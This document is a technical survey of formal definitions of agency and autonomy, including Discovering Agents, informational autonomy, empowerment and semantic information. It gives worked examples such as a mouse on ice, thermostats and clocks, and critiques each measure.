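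Orseau and colleagues classify a triangle that turns at every wall, a close relative of the robot that keeps a wall on its right, as a device. They remark that one is tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, until one notices how simple its rule is. But the four goals they tested were all balloons, so they never compared the rule with a goal involving walls. By the formula of MacDermott and colleagues, the maze robot scores highly for staying beside the wall if the variables include its distance from the wall. Its score for reaching the exit depends on how often following the wall is the shortest way out. AlphaGo's policy network also follows fixed rules, yet Orseau and colleagues count it among the systems that strongly invite the intentional stance.

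## Would the system act differently if its actions had other effects?

The tests that compare goals with rules or with chance start from what a system does, but a system can do the right thing by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water as well as anything could. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tries to exclude such accidents by asking what would happen if the world worked differently. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. By contrast, a firm that has found the most profitable price for its product would change that price if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper therefore defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

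They object that the test of Orseau and colleagues uses only actual behaviour and so might classify the rock as an agent. This seems a little unfair, because "stay as you are" is about as short as a rule can be, so the test would probably favour the device hypothesis. The objection applies better to maximum entropy goal-directedness, which compares a goal only with random guessing. They also object that when a system makes a single choice between two options, its policy is already too short for a goal to summarise.

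### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which goes left or right without knowing where the cheese is. The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice *D*, its position *X* and its success *U*, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The choice affects the position, which affects success. Because the floor is icy, the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9.

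The model then adds a *mechanism variable* for each ordinary variable, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of the position is the slipperiness *p*, the mechanism of success is the cheese probability *q*, and the mechanism of the choice is the mouse's policy. Causal models usually assume that mechanisms do not influence each other. Moving a weather station up a mountain changes the temperature it records, but not the law that relates temperature to altitude. The mouse's policy is different, because the best policy depends on both *p* and *q*. If the mouse goes right, its chance of cheese is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which gives:

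| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Lifting the mouse into the left square during one trial changes its position but not the ice, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Using slipperier ice in every trial changes the mechanism, and the mouse learns about the change by slipping. Kenton and colleagues assume that the mouse faces the same situation many times and changes its policy only between trials. The experimenter determines the policy by watching many trials after the mouse has stopped learning.

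To test whether one variable influences another, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second changes. Moving the cheese from mostly right to mostly left changes the mouse's policy, so the causal diagram gets an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the policy. Changing *p* from 0.75 to 0.25 also changes the policy, which adds an arrow from the ice to the policy. Both arrows run from the consequences of the mouse's choice to the policy that produced it. The mouse has learnt about these consequences from earlier trials, so the arrows don't imply that effects travel back in time.

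The next experiments separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese by lottery, wherever the mouse lands. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Success has no further effects to cut off in this model, so the arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy remains. The experimenter can also cut off the effects of the choice itself, for example by putting the mouse in a random square whatever it does. If the policy then stops responding to the cheese's mechanism, it was responding earlier for the sake of the choice's effect.

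Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if it passes both checks. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. This separates means from ends, which a score based on observed behaviour could not do. It also rules out the falling stone as an agent, although the paper doesn't discuss one. The stone falls the same way whatever its landing would cause, so it has no terminal arrows, however many options the investigator lists for it.

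### What the proof takes for granted

Kenton and colleagues prove that these experiments identify exactly the right decisions and utilities under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one causally connected group, separate from every other agent's.
2. Every agent does what is best for its utility in every situation, including those that the experimenter creates.
3. An agent that is indifferent between several policies chooses among them in a fixed order, so it never switches for no reason.
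4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way.

No real mouse satisfies the second assumption. A mouse that never worked out that very slippery ice reverses its steps would fail part of the test. The fourth assumption matters most for the dispute about agency. It amounts to the claim that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects, which a critic of the definition could well deny. So the theorem shows that the method finds every ideal agent, but not that everything with this pattern of arrows deserves to be called an agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that under weaker conditions the method still finds decisions but may also produce false positives.

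They also show that when the first assumption fails, for example because a person and a robot assistant have the same utility, the method treats the two as one agent. The method also misses agents whose decisions benefit them only through other people's reactions. A shopkeeper who prosecutes thieves purely to deter others gains nothing from the prosecution itself, so the method would not classify prosecuting as a decision.

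### Who sorts the variables?

In the mouse's world, the slipperiness of the ice is obviously a mechanism and the mouse's position is not, but physical systems do not come with their variables sorted this way. Ryan Carey, who had worked with one of the paper's authors on causal diagrams of agents, raised this problem in a comment on Zachary Kenton's forum summary of *Discovering Agents* (2022). Applying the definition to a real system first requires knowing what counts as its policy. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to identify them.

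Tom Everitt, a co-author, agreed that the formalism relies on a division of the variables and pointed to an appendix that derives the division from a repeated game. In the game, a program chooses between options with unknown payoffs, receives a reward and chooses again. Its second-round policy depends on the first reward, which depends on the payoff mechanism. If the investigator leaves the first round's choice and reward out of the diagram, an arrow runs directly from the payoff mechanism to the second-round policy. Merging the two rounds then gives a diagram like the mouse's.

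This helps with systems that face the same situation repeatedly, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a round. For example, a program that learns during a game and forgets everything when the game ends can pass the test if each move is a round, because its policy changes from round to round. It fails if each game is a round, because its policy is then a fixed function from the moves so far to the next move. Roman Leventov, in a comment on *Discovering Agents*, adds that people can switch policies in response to a single event, and that others who know this will take it into account. In such cases there may be no clear division between what happens within a round and what changes between rounds.

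The choice of ordinary variables matters too. Kenton and colleagues consider a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. In a model with all three, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If the investigator omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because its makers would have produced a different one for a different temperature scale. If the investigator omits correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues find all three results reasonable, because somebody did make a decision about the thermometer. But the thermometer itself decides nothing, so finding a "decision" in this sense does not show which object is the agent. The journal abstract, reprinted as Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, says that the algorithm works "given a set of variables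 and under certain assumptions".

Even with the variables settled, the experiments would be laborious. To rule out an arrow between two variables, the basic procedure tries every combination of values of the others. With ten two-valued variables, this takes up to 23,040 comparisons (90 ordered pairs times 256 combinations). In the discussion, Kenton guessed that the amount of work grows with the square of the number of variables, but he seems to have counted only the pairs. The paper notes that more efficient procedures exist. Everitt was not very worried, because he sees the main value of the work as conceptual clarification. He thinks it is important that someone could run the experiments in principle, but he does not expect an algorithm to list the agents in an environment any time soon.

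### When several agents make one

The number of agents can also depend on how finely the model describes a system. Kenton and colleagues discuss the actor-critic design, which is common in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. One part of the program, the critic, predicts the reward for each action, and another part, the actor, takes the action with the highest prediction. Under the causal test, both parts count as agents. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's is the predicted reward. Neither has the actual reward as its utility, although the program as a whole seems to pursue it.

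Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, explain how both descriptions can be right. They count a group as a single agent if a simpler causal model, with one agent in place of the group, makes the right predictions under all interventions that have a counterpart in the simpler model. Suppose going left earns the reward 30% of the time and going right 70%. The critic learns these probabilities and the actor goes right. If someone swaps the probabilities, the critic learns the new ones and the actor goes left. A model without the critic, in which one agent goes wherever the reward is more likely, makes the same predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for all reward probabilities in their one-step example.

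Their basic definition of an agent is something that responds rationally to a utility function. Everything fits this definition, because even a stone is perfectly rational if its utility is the same whatever happens. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

Two agents can share a goal without counting as one agent. In one of their examples, two agents with the same utility each choose 0 or 1. They receive 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both choose 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both, so the pair does not behave like one agent. They would count as one if each chose expecting the other to follow. Kenton and colleagues' method, by contrast, merges any two agents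 that share a utility.

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each vote on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and checked whether a model that treats each country as one agent could predict the new pollution levels. Their baseline assumed that pollution would not change.

| How countries vote | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline |
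|---|---|---|
| Payments make honesty worthwhile, and the greatest total benefit wins | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The success in the first row is unsurprising, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the model assumes. The median vote is better evidence, because nothing guarantees that form. The random citizen makes pollution hard for any model to predict, as the baseline's large error shows, so the last row is weak evidence that such a country is not an agent.

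Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group of parts cannot form a non-trivial higher-level agent if every part has an *independent mechanism*, meaning that it follows the same rule whatever happens to the other mechanisms. The result requires that every intervention in the simpler model has a counterpart in the detailed one, and that the simpler model does not blur the inputs to the supposed agent. If it recorded the temperature only as "cold" or "warm", for example, a change in how cold the cold days were could make a fixed rule appear to change.

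The proof also seems to assume that the simpler model includes everything the parts respond to, a condition the proposition does not list. When a computer runs a learning program, its circuits follow the same rules throughout, and only the contents of its memory change. No rule changes in a model that includes the memory, but the program's policy adapts in a model that leaves it out, as the appendix on repeated games leaves out the first round. The same problem arises for brains, because neurons also obey unchanging physical laws. The result can therefore rule out an agent only relative to a choice of variables.

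### The rewired thermostat

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, so the room gets colder and the thermostat leaves it on. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the finished thermostat is not an agent, because its policy does not change. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would probably have made a thermostat that turns on when the room is warm. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore counts as an agent.

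A thermostat responds to some changes in what its heater can do. If the heater loses half its power, for example, the thermostat runs it for about twice as long. An investigator who recorded only the running time and the average room temperature might mistake this for a change of policy. Cutting off the effects of the choice would reveal the mistake. Unlike the mouse, which stops adapting once its choice makes no difference, a thermostat with a disconnected heater still calls for more heat in a colder room.

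The same comparison applies to a program that learns by reinforcement. If its actions had other effects during training, it would learn a different policy. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, the program usually acts the same way even if the effects of its actions change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but, in general, not the policy it produces. By this reasoning, AlphaGo's policy network would not count as an agent when considered separately from its training, because it would make the same moves if someone changed the rules so that the smaller territory won.

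However, a program can adapt without further training. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* that people can teach language models some things in the prompt, the text the model receives as input. A model told that its controls are reversed may act accordingly, even though its network has not changed. Whether this counts as a new policy again depends on whether a round is one reply or the whole conversation.

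Treating the thermostat and its designers together as an agent places agency in the process that made the thermostat. Leventov finds this odd, since most people think of an agent as a physical object, not an object plus its history. Such combinations also pass too easily. If a plumber chose the rock in the pipe because it fitted, the plumber would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together pass too. Testing an object together with the person who made or chose it shows what that person wanted it to do, but can't distinguish a thermostat from a well-chosen rock.

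Living things raise the same problem. Everitt replied to Carey that humans would have different spinal reflexes if they had evolved under other conditions. He therefore sees a reflex as a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He wanted a further notion of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves, and thought humans would qualify but ants probably would not. A single bacterium probably wouldn't either. If swimming towards food began to carry it into poison, it would probably keep doing so until it died, although its descendants might evolve a different response. This is a problem for a test of agency, because a bacterium tested on its own would get the same result as the stone.

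MacDermott, Fox and colleagues nevertheless include bacteria among agents, because they treat adaptation as a matter of degree. Following Dennett, they distinguish systems that adapt by evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change. According to the Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes several of these researchers, Richens and Everitt later proved that generalising robustly to changed conditions requires a causal model. A graded measure could rank the bacterium above the stone, but only if it counts adaptation over generations. Thermostats also adapt on that timescale, since manufacturers would soon redesign them.

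Kenton and colleagues' definition gives the same result for the maze robot, which they do not discuss, as for the thermostat. If someone swaps the robot's motors so that steering right turns it left, the robot keeps applying its old rule and loses the wall. The programmer would have written the opposite rule for such motors, so the robot fails the test alone but passes when it is considered together with its programmer. Running a fixed program does not by itself make the robot fail. Suppose the programmer adds a rule that reverses the steering whenever a correction takes the robot further from the wall. The robot now adapts to the swapped motors by itself, even though its program is still fixed and the same person set its goal. It would still fail if the effects of its actions changed in a way the program does not cover, for example if the steering began to control the speed.

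## How far a system determines its own state and its surroundings

A maze robot with an unchanging program fails the causal test when someone swaps its motors. But systems with unchanging rules differ in how much their surroundings control them. A weathervane points wherever the wind pushes it, while a wristwatch keeps running whatever the weather. Measures of autonomy are meant to quantify this difference.

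Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed a measure that many later studies build on. It makes two demands on a system. The environment must not fix the system's next state (non-heteronomy), and the system's own past must help to fix it (self-determination). Write *S* for the system's present state, *S*′ for its next state and *E* for the recent history of the environment:

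Non-heteronomy: *H*(*S*′|*E*) > 0

Self-determination: *H*(*S*′|*S*,*E*) < *H*(*S*′|*E*)

Autonomy: *A* = *H*(*S*′|*E*) − *H*(*S*′|*S*,*E*) = *I*(*S*′;*S*|*E*)

The score measures, in bits, how much knowing the system's own state improves a prediction already based on the environment's history.

### Four one-bit systems

Suppose a system is always in state 0 or 1, and the environment sends it the result of a fair, independent coin toss at every step. Its score depends on the rule it follows:

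| System | Next state | Uncertainty once the input is known | Uncertainty once its own state is known too | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Same as the input | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Exclusive-or | Flips if the input is 1, otherwise stays | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Randomiser | A fresh coin toss of its own | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Clock | Always flips | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

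The copier scores 0 because its input determines everything it does. The randomiser is unaffected by its input, but its own past doesn't help to determine its next state either, so it also scores 0 despite being unpredictable. The exclusive-or system's response to its input depends on its current state, much as people say an animal's reaction depends on its mood.

The clock ignores its surroundings and does the same thing forever, yet it scores as highly as the exclusive-or system if the person doing the calculation does not know how it started. Someone who knows that it started at 0 can work out its state at every later step, so there is no uncertainty to remove and the score drops to 0. When the starting state is unknown, clocks with more states score higher. A digital watch can show 86,400 different times of day, so it scores log₂ 86,400, or 16.4 bits.

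A falling stone also gets a positive score if the observer does not know when it began to fall, because its next position depends on its present height and speed and not on the history of the air around it. In a summary of the work, also titled *Autonomy*, Bertschinger (2009) reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. The stone example suggests that any persistent state can count as memory here, whether or not the system uses it.

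### When the system controls its surroundings

Accounting for the environment's history can also hide autonomy. Suppose a lamp beside the clock displays the clock's state one step late. Anyone who watches the lamp can predict the clock, so *H*(*S*′|*E*) is 0 and the clock's score falls from 1 bit to 0, although the lamp has no effect on the clock.

For systems that fully control their environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore leave the environment out and use the plain mutual information between successive states:

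*A*\* = *I*(*S*′;*S*)

This restores the clock's score to 1 bit. But suppose the lamp alternates on its own and the system copies it one step late. The system's states still alternate, so *A*\* is also 1 bit, even though the lamp now controls everything the system does. In both cases, an observer sees a lamp and a system that alternate and are always in opposite states. Because the two records are identical, no calculation on them can show whether the lamp controls the system or the system controls the lamp.

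An intervention can distinguish the clock from the copier. If someone switches the lamp by hand, the copier follows the lamp while the clock carries on as before. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a causal version of their measure for cases where the investigator knows how the parts affect each other.

The exclusive-or system remains a problem even then. Its present state alone, like the position of one switch for the staircase lamp, gives no information about its next state, so it scores 0 on *A*\*, but it still scores 1 bit on *A*. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) uses it as the standard example of synergy, where predicting the next state requires knowing both the system and its environment. *A* attributes the whole bit to the system. *Reconciling emergences*, a paper on how wholes relate to their parts, criticises conditional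 mutual information for lumping together what a variable reveals alone and what it reveals only in combination with another. Interventions do not separate the two contributions, since changing either the state or the input changes the result. Bertschinger and colleagues concede that in such cases nobody can attribute the cause to the system or the environment alone.

The difference between the two scores, *A*\* − *A*, equals what Krakauer and colleagues call non-trivial informational closure, which is high when a system has information about its environment but receives little new information from it. Some researchers use it to measure how much a system models its environment. The clock with the lamp scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit, but if either models the other, the lamp models the clock. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the score cannot be used to distinguish a model from what it models.

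Bertschinger and colleagues tried their measure on simple automata, an agent moving in space, and gliders in the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. They had taken the division between system and environment for granted, but found that it was less straightforward than it seemed.

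### Stones, pebbles and prediction errors

Laboratory data seldom come as single bits with known probabilities. Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, offers a version for measured quantities that vary over time. It borrows from econometrics the idea of Granger causality: one series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. Seth reverses the comparison, and asks how much a variable's own past improves predictions beyond what the environment's past provides. *Assessment of cerebrovascular interactions and control in coronary artery disease patients*, which applies this measure to patients under anaesthesia, gives the formula as the logarithm of a ratio of two error variances:

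*G* = ln (error variance using the environment's past alone / error variance using the environment's past and the variable's own past)

A score of 0 means the variable's own past doesn't help predict it. Investigators usually obtain the prediction errors by fitting linear equations, which might miss nonlinear dependence. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) show in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* that if the data follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, Granger causality is exactly twice the corresponding quantity in information theory, so the linear method loses nothing.

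In Seth's simulation of predators and prey, evolution increased autonomy in this sense. That fits the idea that autonomy is useful to living things, but inertia also increases autonomy. Suppose a large stone keeps 90% of its excess warmth from one hour to the next and a pebble keeps 50%, and both also undergo unrecorded random changes, such as from gusts of wind. If *a* is the fraction kept, the formula becomes ln [1/(1 − *a*²)]. The stone's autonomy is then 1.66 and the pebble's is 0.29, because the stone cools more slowly.

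### Ninety-seven small automata

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared many such measures on artificial agents that she could examine in full. Each agent was a small program made of deterministic logic gates, with sensors, three motor outputs and at most four hidden units between them. The gates' rules and wiring evolved over tens of thousands of generations but stayed fixed during an individual's life.

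The agents had to follow a path on a grid, where a signal at each bend showed whether to turn left or right. They gained a point for every location on the path and lost a quarter of a point for every step off it. In the easiest version, the signals always meant the same thing. In the others, their meaning changed at random from trial to trial, so an agent did best by finding out what they meant and remembering it.

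| Signals | Evolutionary runs | Runs whose final agent completed every path |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with fixed meanings | 50 | 50 |
| Two, with changing meanings | 50 | 31 |
| Four, with changing meanings | 50 | 16 |

Albantakis analysed the 97 successful agents. They had evolved very different wiring, so a measure that gives similar scores to all agents with the same task probably reflects the task, while one that varies among them reflects how they are built.

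| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutual information between sensors and motors | Always the same for two agents with the same input-output behaviour |
| Informational autonomy *A*, from recorded activity | About 0 bits with fixed meanings and about 1 bit with changing ones, with little variation between agents |
| Causal version of *A*, from interventions | Higher when meanings change, but varies widely between agents with the same task |
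| Integrated information, Φ | Zero for any network without feedback between its hidden units, however well it performs |
| Share of hidden units in causing movements | Varies widely, and unrelated to the other autonomy measures |

The bit of autonomy in the harder versions is probably the agent's memory of which signal means left. This memory came from the environment, and Albantakis calculated the score from only the last four sensor readings. She points out that the score might vanish if the calculation included more of the past. With a long enough history, *A* might measure only random noise inside the system, and an animal would then count as less autonomous the more an observer learned about its upbringing. The same problem applies to *E. coli*, which can detect an increase in food only by remembering how much there was a few seconds earlier. Albantakis argues that memory frees a system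 from its immediate surroundings and should not be discounted altogether, but this does not settle how much of the past to include.

Leaving out the environment does not solve the problem. These agents' *A*\* scores correlated at 0.99 with the entropy of their states. This is expected of machines without randomness, whose *A*\* mostly reflects how many different states they pass through. The watch scored well for the same reason.

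Albantakis concludes more broadly that how a system works matters for its autonomy, so two systems with the same behaviour can differ widely in autonomy. The 1943 essay took the opposite approach. Her results clearly show that the causal measures respond to internal structure, but a further argument is needed to show that this structure is what people mean by autonomy. Part of the difference may be behavioural, since two agents that both complete the path could behave differently elsewhere. An intervention that puts them into unusual states would reveal this, but it would also put them into states they never reach in practice, and it is not obvious that these should count.

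### Integrated information

Φ comes from integrated information theory, which was developed as a theory of consciousness. To calculate it, the investigator measures how strongly a system's present state constrains its past and future states, then divides the system in two where this weakens the constraints least. Φ is the amount of constraint lost. Two watches side by side have a Φ of zero as a pair, because separating them loses nothing. This corrects a weakness of informational autonomy, which gives the pair twice the score of a single watch if their settings are independent.

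Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia (2018), in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, tried to turn Φ into a measure of agency. They started from the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, but objected to identifying the individual first and then specifying which conditions it can modulate. In their three-unit model, the environment affects the sensor, the sensor affects the motor, and the motor affects the environment. The motor also affects the sensor directly, through a connection whose strength they varied.

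When this connection is weak, Φ is highest for all three units together, so nothing marks off an agent from its environment. When it is strong, Φ is highest for the sensor and motor, but by then they respond mostly to each other and are almost blind to what is outside. At a strength of about 1.1, the lead passes back and forth as the units change state. Aguilera and colleagues take this shifting to be the mark of agency, because the agent connects to its environment at some moments and disconnects at others. If ΔΦ is the Φ of the sensor and motor minus that of all three units, their measure is:

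agency = average of |ΔΦ| − |average of ΔΦ|

If the sensor and motor lead by 0.2 half the time and trail by 0.2 the other half, the score is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. If they always lead by 0.2, the score is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

To test whether agency in this sense is useful, Aguilera and colleagues evolved agents to stay in whichever of two squares was lit. The light switched squares at random, with a probability of 1/32 at each step. They repeated the experiment with 36 strengths of connection between agent and environment, and examined the 20 best agents for each. Most agents scored zero for agency at most strengths, but at a strength of around 1 most scored above zero. They speculate that the signal there was just clear enough to make the task possible but too noisy for agents to succeed through simple reactions alone.

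The result is suggestive, but it means that an agent can usually do this task as well as any other agent without having agency by this definition. The calculation is also hard to extend beyond toy models. Three units can be divided into two groups in three ways, but 302 units, the number of neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, can be divided in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways.

### Influence on the surroundings

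A watch can score 16 bits for autonomy without affecting anything around it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure of outward influence in 2005, which they called *empowerment*. It is the largest amount of information that a system's actions can transmit to its own later observations:

empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*;*O*′)

Here *A* is the action, *O*′ is the later observation, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. Engineers calculate the capacity of a telephone line in the same way, but here the channel runs from the system's actions through the world to its sensors. A robot with no sensors therefore has zero empowerment, even if its actions change its surroundings a great deal.

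Suppose a robot on a grid can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions, and it can see where it ends up. In the open, it can reach five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three squares and its empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. With two moves instead of one, it can reach 13 squares in the open (3.70 bits) and 6 from the corner (2.58 bits). If its wheels slip so badly that its moves don't affect where it ends up, its empowerment is zero.

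Because empowerment is about what actions could do, it picks up the influence of a perfect thermostat, which passive records miss.

For the same reason, we can learn little from empowerment about the system that chooses the actions. The robot loses a third of its score by driving into a corner, although nothing inside it has changed. A bacterium in evenly mixed sugar water has zero empowerment over what it senses, because the concentration is the same whichever way it swims, and it gains some as soon as a gradient forms. Since the formula replaces the system's actual policy with whichever one transmits the most information, a robot that explores the whole grid scores the same as one that never moves, when both are in the same cell. Empowerment may explain why an agent would avoid corners, but because it depends only on a system's body and situation, it can't be used to establish that the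 system is an agent.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel et al., 2025) defines *plasticity* as the influence of an agent's observations on its later actions. Empowerment is the influence of its actions on its later observations. The paper measures both with the same form of mutual information, which counts only influence running forward in time. The watch has no plasticity, because nothing it could observe changes what it does, so requiring both plasticity and empowerment would exclude it.

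Their main result is that an agent cannot be as responsive (plastic) as possible and as influential as possible at the same time. Suppose an agent and a machine send each other one bit per step. If the machine tosses a coin and the agent repeats the result, the agent has 1 bit of plasticity per step and no influence. If they swap roles, the agent has 1 bit of influence per step and no plasticity. If each repeats the other, the same bits go back and forth and neither passes on anything new. These figures describe what the agent actually does, whereas empowerment in its original form describes the most it could do.

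### Two proposals from 2026

Hafez and colleagues object that empowerment covers only influence from the agent to the environment. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a measure of how tightly the two are coupled, which they call *bi-predictability*. If *S* is the state on which an agent acts, *A* its action and *S*′ the next state, the formula is:

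*P* = *I*(*S*,*A*;*S*′) / [*H*(*S*) + *H*(*A*) + *H*(*S*′)]

They also give three conditions for agency. The state must not fully determine the action, so *H*(*A*|*S*) > 0. The action must affect the next state, so *I*(*A*;*S*′|*S*) > 0. Predicting the next state from the current state and action must be harder or easier than inferring the current state and action from the next state, so *H*(*S*′|*S*,*A*) − *H*(*S*,*A*|*S*′) must not be zero.

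For a system without actions, *P* cannot exceed 0.5. Hafez and colleagues ran 600 simulations of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another). Its *P* was about 0.48, close to this limit, and the asymmetry between forward and backward prediction was almost zero. For trained programs that control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they found a *P* of 0.33 and an asymmetry of −0.56. They interpret this contrast as the difference between physics and agency.

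Much of this follows from the formulas. The asymmetry always equals *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*) − *H*(*A*|*S*). If a system's statistics are constant over time, *S* and *S*′ have the same entropy, so the asymmetry is −*H*(*A*|*S*). The third condition then only repeats the first, and any system without an action variable must score zero, whether it is a pendulum or a roulette wheel. The formula for *P* also partly explains its lower value. If state, action and next state all have the same entropy, *P* cannot exceed 1/3, even when every outcome is perfectly predictable.

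The conditions also favour faulty machines. The state of the room fully determines what a perfect thermostat does, so the thermostat fails the first two conditions. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, its action has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and it passes both. Bi-predictability has better support as a way to detect disturbances, which doesn't require *P* to have anything to do with agency. In 168 trials with disturbances such as altered gravity or noisy sensors, a monitor based on *P* and its components detected 89.3% of them, compared with 44.0% for one based on the robot's reward.

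Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, starts from the difference between what a system causes and what merely happens to it. *Agency gain* is how much better a predictor does when it knows the system's action:

agency gain = error without knowing the action − error knowing the action

Ye, an independent researcher, tested this on a small neural network that predicts four noisy wave signals and can shift one of them by acting. To check that a gain comes from the action's real effect, Ye replaces the predictor's action input with zero while the action still affects the signal. If the error rises, the predictor was relying on that effect.

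To test what a network represents about itself, Ye trained two networks to track whether they were currently acting. In the first, the network's own internal state produced the actions. In the second, random noise with the same statistics replaced those actions. Both learnt the task, with accuracies of 95.3% and 91.9%. Ye then removed the training signal and ran them for another 5,000 steps. The first network was still 94.9% accurate, while the second fell to 53.9%, close to chance. Ye concludes that a network retains a representation of its own acting only while this helps it predict. The representation was narrow, however. In another experiment, a classifier reading the network's state recognised only 12.3% of the moments just after a period of acting had ended.

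This supports Ye's account of self-representation more than it supports agency gain as a test. The formula does not depend on whose action it is. A predictor that receives data on when the neighbours turn on their sprinkler will predict a wet lawn better, and the gain is the same as if it controlled the sprinkler. The gain can also disappear for a real agent if a fixed rule determines the action from the internal state and both predictors have access to that state, because a good enough predictor can then work out the action without receiving it as input.

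### A thermostat with a memory

A thermostat's scores have to be calculated from the formulas. One that switches on below 20 degrees and off above is a copier, with 0 bits of informational autonomy. Most real thermostats have a gap between the two thresholds to avoid constant switching. They might switch on below 19 degrees, switch off above 21 and stay as they are in between. If the room is between these temperatures half of the time, and the heater is then equally likely to be on or off, the thermostat's own state adds half a bit to a prediction from the latest temperature. This half bit disappears if the prediction uses the full temperature record, because the state of the switch depends only on whether the room was last below 19 degrees or above 21. Either kind of thermostat has a Φ of zero if its sensor drives its switch without feedback inside the device.

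The thermostat's empowerment is half a bit, the amount of information the heater in the earlier example can transmit to the room. It rises to one bit if the thermostat also senses the weather.

The maze robot scores zero for informational autonomy if it reacts only to what its sensors detect at that moment. But fixed rules don't necessarily lead to a low score, as Albantakis's agents with a memory show. A program that only plays back a stored list of 1,000 steps, started at an unknown point, would score about 10 for autonomy. The robot's empowerment depends on its body and the maze, so a better program than wall-following would not change it.

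## Information that a system needs to keep existing

A program that plays back a stored list can score 10 bits for autonomy even if nothing depends on the list. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) count only the information that helps a system keep existing. They call this *semantic information* because it has significance for the system, and distinguish it from *syntactic information*, which is any statistical dependence between a system and its surroundings.

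Economists usually treat information as significant if it helps someone reach a goal, such as a profit on the stock market, but the analyst chooses that goal. Many philosophers of biology base significance on natural selection instead. On their view, a small black spot in a frog's visual field means a fly because frogs that snapped at such spots in the past ate more flies. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject both approaches. They object that the second makes significance depend on a system's history and doesn't cover things that did not evolve. They want a definition that applies to any physical system, and the only goal they assume is continued existence.

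### Scrambling what a system knows

To apply the definition, an investigator first picks a system, an environment, a timescale, and starting probabilities for the states of the system and environment. The investigator also needs a measure of the system's *viability*, which is how well it still exists at the end. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the system's entropy, so a system is more viable if it stays within fewer states. The investigator then scrambles the correlation between system and environment, and the resulting drop in viability is the *value* of the information.

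They illustrate this with rocks, hurricanes and birds. Swapping rocks between fields won't make any more of them crumble to dust within a year. Hurricanes moved to other warm seas under cool air will be just as intact after an hour. But birds that have hidden food and remember where it is will be more likely to die within a year if they are moved to random places. Information about their surroundings therefore greatly helps these birds survive, but does almost nothing to keep rocks and hurricanes intact.

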